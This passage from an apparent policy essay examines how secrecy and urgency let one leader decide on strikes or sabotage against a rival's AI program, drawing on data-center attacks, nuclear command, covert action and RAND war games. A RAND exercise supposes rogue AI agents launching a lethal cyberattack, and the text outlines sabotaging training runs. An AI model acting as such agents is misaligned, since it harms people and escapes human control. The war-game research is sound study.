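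The aim is also disputed. Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to learn how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The claim has some basis, since the US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a newsletter article, says that this is the unclassified version of Claude and that the military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

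NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*, an analysis by a researcher at Georgia Tech, gives reasons for doubt. American rules normally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on military bases, so these buildings may have held none. Iran also launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and only a small share of those that hit civilian targets, such as airports and hotels, hit data centers. Data centers are large, fragile and badly defended, so Iran may have hit them because they were easy targets. It may also have wanted to punish the Emirates for its ties with the United States.

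Later events make deliberate targeting more likely, at least from the end of March. Iran threatened 18 technology companies by name, including Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. It hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again on April 1, and the Revolutionary Guards repeated their claim that the data centers supported enemy operations (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026). A missile, apparently American or Israeli, had similarly hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11.

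Even if the Guards were telling the truth, they wanted to hinder the enemy's use of computers in a war already under way. Nobody in Tehran seems to have thought that bombing a cloud region used by banks would stop the United States from developing better AI. The strikes were therefore not preventive attacks, and we can't learn from them which leaders would order one.

They do show that a country under heavy bombardment can disable much of a major company's regional network with a few drones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, points out that an attacker can shut down a data center by destroying some of its cooling units without touching the servers. But damaging a building is much easier than setting back an AI program, because the developer can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere and move the work to other computers. Vogt and Kollars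 (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the enormous new AI campuses to become strategic targets. The more a country concentrates its training in a few such campuses, the closer it comes to the position of Iraq in 1981, which had one reactor that mattered.

### How single is the choice?

An order to bomb a data center has most of the properties that make a leader's temperament important. A leader gives it at a known time and could refuse to give it, and nobody can take it back. A US president has shown that he can give such an order without approval from Congress. But a leader who wants to stop a rival's AI has other options that are much less like a declaration of war.

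Sabotage is the obvious way to attack a rival's data centers. George W. Bush approved a secret cyber operation against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and Obama continued it. The computer worm, later called Stuxnet, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010. An attacker could similarly sabotage an AI developer by corrupting its training data, planting errors in its code or damaging its power supply. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so the developer might not know that anyone had interfered.

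A campaign like this can consist of dozens of approvals over several years and two presidencies. Each one is small and seems deniable, so even a cautious president might agree to all of them, as in the earlier example of 20 linked steps. Citizens can't punish a leader for an operation they never hear about, which removes much of the difference between an elected president and a personalist ruler. Researchers on war would miss most of it, because a hidden computer attack doesn't count as a militarized dispute. Mueller points out that secrecy also weakens the threat of retaliation, since the victim has to know whom to punish. But a victim that does find out may retaliate openly.

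A leader would also have trouble knowing when to strike. Israel could watch one building go up in the Syrian desert and knew that it had to act before the reactor started running. A data center looks much the same from above whether it trains a military system or serves a shopping site. Satellites can show its size and power supply, but not the better methods that account for much of the progress in AI. A leader would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages and published test results, and on subordinates' willingness to admit how little these prove. Frightened subordinates could do more harm here than in an ordinary war, where the enemy's tanks are visible.

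AGI might also arrive without a recognizable moment. Stokes acknowledges that his four phases could blur together if its emergence is "neither discrete nor observable." After a nuclear test, everybody knows that the time for prevention is over. If AI gets a little better every month and experts still disagree about whether it counts as AGI, a leader can always wait another month, without knowing which chance to act is the last. The most likely result is that nobody attacks, which would fit Burdette and Demelash's estimate. But a leader who became convinced that the last chance had come might act on very poor evidence.

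Governments can set a trigger for deciding whether to strike, just as developers set capability thresholds for their own decisions. If officials agreed in advance that a training run above a certain size was intolerable, and prepared a list of targets, a president might have to decide within hours whether to attack. CNAS recommends that the US government do part of this groundwork by tracking the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. Having a plan ready makes an attack easier to order, but it also forces someone to estimate the retaliation beforehand. For most of a year before China's nuclear test, Johnson had Kennedy's studies of how to stop the Chinese bomb, but he did not use them.

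## How secrecy and urgency leave the choice to one leader

Researchers who compare regimes count the United States as a democracy in every year of their data, because voters, courts and Congress can punish or remove a president. But these checks constrain some decisions less than others. A president with a few hours to decide whether to bomb a Chinese data center would consult a handful of people, and nobody else could object because they wouldn't know about the plan. For that one decision, the president would be almost as unconstrained as a personalist ruler.

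### How the circle closes

The process usually starts when officials classify what they know about a rival's AI program, often for good reasons, since publishing it could expose a spy or warn the target. Only people with the right clearance and a specific need can then see it, which excludes the public, most legislators and most of the government's own experts. Even Harry Truman, as vice president, knew nothing of the Manhattan Project.

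When a decision is secret and urgent, fewer advisers take part, and the leader largely decides who they are. After American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, John F. Kennedy discussed them with a small group of advisers for six days before he told the public. He chose to include a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader well, but could just as easily have left him out.

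A tight deadline makes it hard for a legislature to hold hearings or demand better evidence. Legislators can still vote quickly, but a quick vote may do little to check the leader. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized force against whoever the president determined was responsible. Only one of the 519 members who voted opposed the authorization, and presidents relied on it for more than 20 years.

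Finally, the leader can replace ordinary procedure with emergency powers. A US president can declare a national emergency with a signature, which gives the president access to special powers in more than 120 laws. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto that vote, so in practice ending it against the president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued.

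Leaders can also create the urgency themselves, as Pete Hegseth did with his three-day deadline for Anthropic. Most AI decisions that resemble a decision to go to war allow more than three days. A megaproject takes years, so a president who says there is no time to ask Congress is making a political choice. The strike on a data center fits the pattern best, because a public debate would warn the target.

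### Nuclear weapons and covert action

The United States routinely leaves two kinds of decision to one person. One is whether to use nuclear weapons. Truman kept that decision for himself after Nagasaki, and in 1948 his National Security Council confirmed that it belonged to the president. Under the same rule, a president can now order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or the defense secretary.

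To order a nuclear strike, the US president contacts a military command center, confirms their identity with a code and chooses a plan. Officers then pass the order to the crews. Several steps require two people to act together, but they check only that the order is genuine and do not judge whether it is wise. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether it was illegal.

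The usual justification for letting the US president alone order a nuclear strike is speed. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and after the military detected it and assessed the warning, the president might have less than ten minutes to respond. But the president has the same authority when no missile is coming and there is plenty of time. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to require a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike, but none has become law.

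Officials have sometimes tried to add a check of their own. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's last defense secretary, later said that during Nixon's final days in office he had told commanders to consult him before carrying out unusual White House orders. It's doubtful whether he had the legal authority to do this.

The other standing example is covert action, a secret operation abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president has to sign a written *finding* that the operation is necessary and normally has to inform the intelligence committees of Congress. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders. They can object but can't veto the operation, and secrecy rules prevent them from objecting publicly.

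Even this limited check has failed. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved arms sales to Iran in a signed finding and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Congress found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

A president could use the same procedure to approve a campaign to sabotage a rival's training runs. If the military carried it out as a cyber operation, the president might not need a finding, because a 2018 law treats many secret military cyber operations as ordinary military activity.

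### Rehearsing an AI crisis

No president has yet faced a crisis over AGI, so the nearest evidence comes from exercises. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of them with policymakers, executives and academics. Girven, who works on the series, describes an early stage, when his team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. The crises included economic disruption, cyberattacks and rogue AI agents. A later report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), drew on ten exercises in which 119 participants responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus.

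*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a role-playing exercise in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation, to respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise a president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, the group discusses the first reports of the crisis and recommends what the president should do. In the second, it gets worse or unexpected news and makes another recommendation.

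*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the exercise closest to the launch of a megaproject. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted direct government support.

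Participants disagreed mainly about what AGI would do. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures.

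That last result is the most relevant here because everybody had received the same reports. People wanted to bypass normal procedure because of what they believed about AGI and how much time was left, although the scenario did not force them to. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre similarly warned that beliefs about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology itself.

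The participants mostly recommended ways to get better information. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claim to have reached AGI was true and whether the lead would last. They also wanted an agreed way for officials and AI companies to work together. Many favored investing more, loosening energy regulations and giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

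The Robot Insurgency exercise, which RAND ran four times in 2025, is more like the decision to strike. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for preempting China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to contain it. Fear of further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive and preventive measures.

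In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. Any government that had spent that week mobilizing against China would now need China's help. Participants recognized that they could not do both, and asked for faster ways to identify an attacker. They also listed measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

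Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that governments in the exercises depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations moved too slowly to help. In a real crisis, developers' executives would therefore be part of the small group around the leader. They don't fear the leader as a dictator's subordinates do, but they may want something from the government. In Two Moonshots, the company that claimed to have AGI was also asking for government support.

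### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game about the future of AI, in which teams play governments and AI companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. The games tended to turn into races, and no team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. Teams that had fallen behind often attacked the leading team.

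That last pattern differs from Burdette and Demelash's argument that the leading country is more likely to attack. Players may attack more readily than governments would, because a losing team has nothing to protect once the game ends.

The game also includes domestic checks. When the American team tried to take over an AI company, it faced stand-ins for Congress and the courts. This makes the game more realistic than one in which a team just announces what its country does, but the facilitators have to decide how strong the checks are, and nobody knows how strong they would be in a real emergency.

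### What role-play leaves out

The RAND exercises described here leave out the president. Participants recommend a course of action, but nobody has to decide whether to follow it and then face the consequences. The exercises can show what advisers might say, but not whether a bold president would follow cautious advice or a cautious one would resist pressure to act.

Participants also differ from the people they play. Smith and colleagues report that 50 people took part in the four Robot Insurgency exercises. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven from the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. None had to worry about an election, a coup or a trial, and an American expert who plays China's government is no substitute for Xi Jinping.

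Real companies have departed from one of the patterns in Intelligence Rising, as Anthropic did when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. The game's players have no employees who might resign or customers who might sue, so they have less reason to be cautious. But a losing team doesn't go bankrupt, so they also have less reason to take desperate risks. It's hard to say which of these differences skews the game's results more.

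The people who design a scenario also decide how urgent it is. A two-hour session makes a quick decision feel natural, even when the Chinese program in the story would need 12 months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that journalists treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat because serious people take them seriously. Lawson was writing about AI companies' rehearsals of a major cyberattack, but the warning applies to any exercise, which can show how people reason once a crisis has started but not how likely the crisis is.

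### Whether advisers moderate a leader

Even a small circle might help if advisers corrected a leader's mistakes. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this in three large experiments on three habits of thought that tend to make people more hawkish. People distrust an offer because an adversary made it, assume that harm was intentional, and take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

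Some participants decided alone and others in groups, where either everyone had an equal say or one person was in charge. The groups were just as biased as the individuals, and how they were organized made no significant difference. More diverse groups did no better and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Wayne told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that the findings challenge the idea that groups are a panacea. Based on the findings, Kertzer thought more discussion probably would not have made Vladimir Putin less willing to take risks in Ukraine.

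The third bias could matter a great deal for AI. A president who has been told that the United States is about to lose its lead is choosing between losses, and people in that position tend to gamble. If everyone in the room sees the situation the same way, discussion may not help.

The experiments are limited because the participants were ordinary people who had no intelligence service and had never worked together. The result also concerns biases that nearly everyone shares. Advisers can still correct a leader's individual mistake, such as a wrong belief about how many missiles the enemy has, if they know better and dare to say so.

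American presidents seem to listen to their advisers. Across 2,685 recorded deliberations between presidents and advisers from 1947 to 1988, more aggressive choices were more likely when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. But presidents appoint their advisers, and in a secret crisis they also choose which ones to consult, so a small circle of advisers may reflect the leader's temperament more than restrain it.

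The leader's own experience matters too. In *No Substitute for Experience*, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders (2017) compared the Gulf War of 1991 with the 2003 invasion of Iraq to examine how the balance of experience between presidents and advisers affects decisions about war. Several of the same people advised George H. W. Bush in the first war and his son in the second. The elder Bush knew enough about foreign policy to notice a weak plan, which gave his advisers a reason to prepare carefully. In her account, experienced advisers could not make up for the younger Bush's inexperience. Hardly any president will have experience of AGI, and the advisers who understand it best may come from the companies building it.

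Saunders argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that advisers, legislators and military leaders constrain American presidents more than voters do, and that these elites can make war easier as well as harder. They are often more hawkish than the public. A president with a reputation as a dove needs their support and may fight a war to get it, as Lyndon Johnson did in Vietnam, partly to protect his domestic program. Elites can also force a president to end a war.

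The Cuban missile crisis fits her argument quite well. Most of Kennedy's advisers leaned toward an air strike at first, and days of secret discussion gave him time to choose a naval blockade instead. When he told congressional leaders, two powerful senators, Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright, urged him to invade Cuba. Consulting Congress earlier might have made war more likely. A less cautious president could have used the same secrecy to order the air strike on the first day.

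### What happens to the gap between regimes

If urgency and secrecy weaken the checks on every leader, democracies and dictatorships should behave more alike in these crises, and individual leaders should matter more. As an invented example, suppose a cautious leader wants to take a dangerous step in 10 percent of crises and a bold leader in 50 percent. In ordinary times, a democracy's institutions stop 80 percent of these attempts. In a secret and urgent crisis they stop only 20 percent, and in a personalist regime institutions stop none.

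| Situation | Cautious leader acts | Bold leader acts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, ordinary times | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Democracy, secret and urgent crisis | 8% | 40% | 24% |
| Personalist regime | 10% | 50% | 30% |

The average gap between the two regimes falls from 24 percentage points to 6. Within the democracy, the difference between a cautious and a bold president grows from 8 points to 32. In a crisis like this, whether the president was cautious or bold would therefore matter more than which regime was involved.

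Research on war offers some indirect support for this argument. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz found that a leader's appetite for risk matters more in autocracies, and Whitlark found that presidents' beliefs shaped responses to nuclear programs. But the data on disputes can't test the argument directly, because they record the regime and the year but not how many people knew about an order before the leader gave it.

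The gap would probably not close completely. Personalist regimes may select bolder leaders. If 70 percent of personalist rulers were bold and only 30 percent of elected leaders were, the averages would be 38 and 22 percent even if no leader faced any checks. American advisers also have much less to fear than a dictator's, since they may lose their jobs for bringing bad news but don't expect to go to prison. Secrecy makes it harder to stop a president, but it doesn't make advisers as afraid to speak as a dictator's are.

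### Punishment afterward

Courts, legislators and officials can still act once a decision becomes public, as the Supreme Court did when it made Truman return the steel mills. If leaders expect such a response, they may hold back even when nobody can stop them at the time. A president who decides with only a few advisers would then still differ from a personalist ruler, because the president would have to answer for the decision later.

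Leaders sometimes seem to think this way. In August 2013 the British parliament voted against joining an attack on Syria over its use of chemical weapons. Two days later Barack Obama, who had been preparing to order strikes, announced that he would ask Congress first. He believed he had the authority to attack without asking, but he did not want to bear the responsibility alone. Congress looked likely to refuse, and he accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead.

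This reply depends on how likely punishment is. Prosecutors convicted 11 people over the Iran arms sales and the related secret funding of Nicaraguan rebels. But courts overturned some of the convictions, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, and Reagan completed his term. After Trump bombed Iran in June 2025, the Senate rejected a resolution to limit further attacks, 53 to 47. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. A president in a second term can't run again, so voters can punish only the president's party.

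Secrecy lowers the chance further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a president expects to gain 10 from a secret operation and to lose 50 if it becomes public. If the chance of exposure is one in two, the expected loss is 25 and the president should refuse. If the chance is only one in ten, the expected loss is 5 and the operation looks worthwhile. A covert attack on training runs would probably be closer to the second case, since even the victim might not notice it, whereas the bombing of a data center would become public within hours.

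Later punishment also can't undo an irreversible decision, such as a strike that starts a war, though the prospect of it can deter a leader who thinks about it in advance. The legislature would have more influence if it prepared before the crisis. In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives took part in an exercise about Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Congress could also decide in advance which actions against a foreign AI program need its approval and which members must be told beforehand.

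Fear of punishment can also push a leader to act. In his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy recalled telling his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted against the missiles, and the president agreed. A president told that China was months away from AGI might fear blame for inaction more than blame for a strike.
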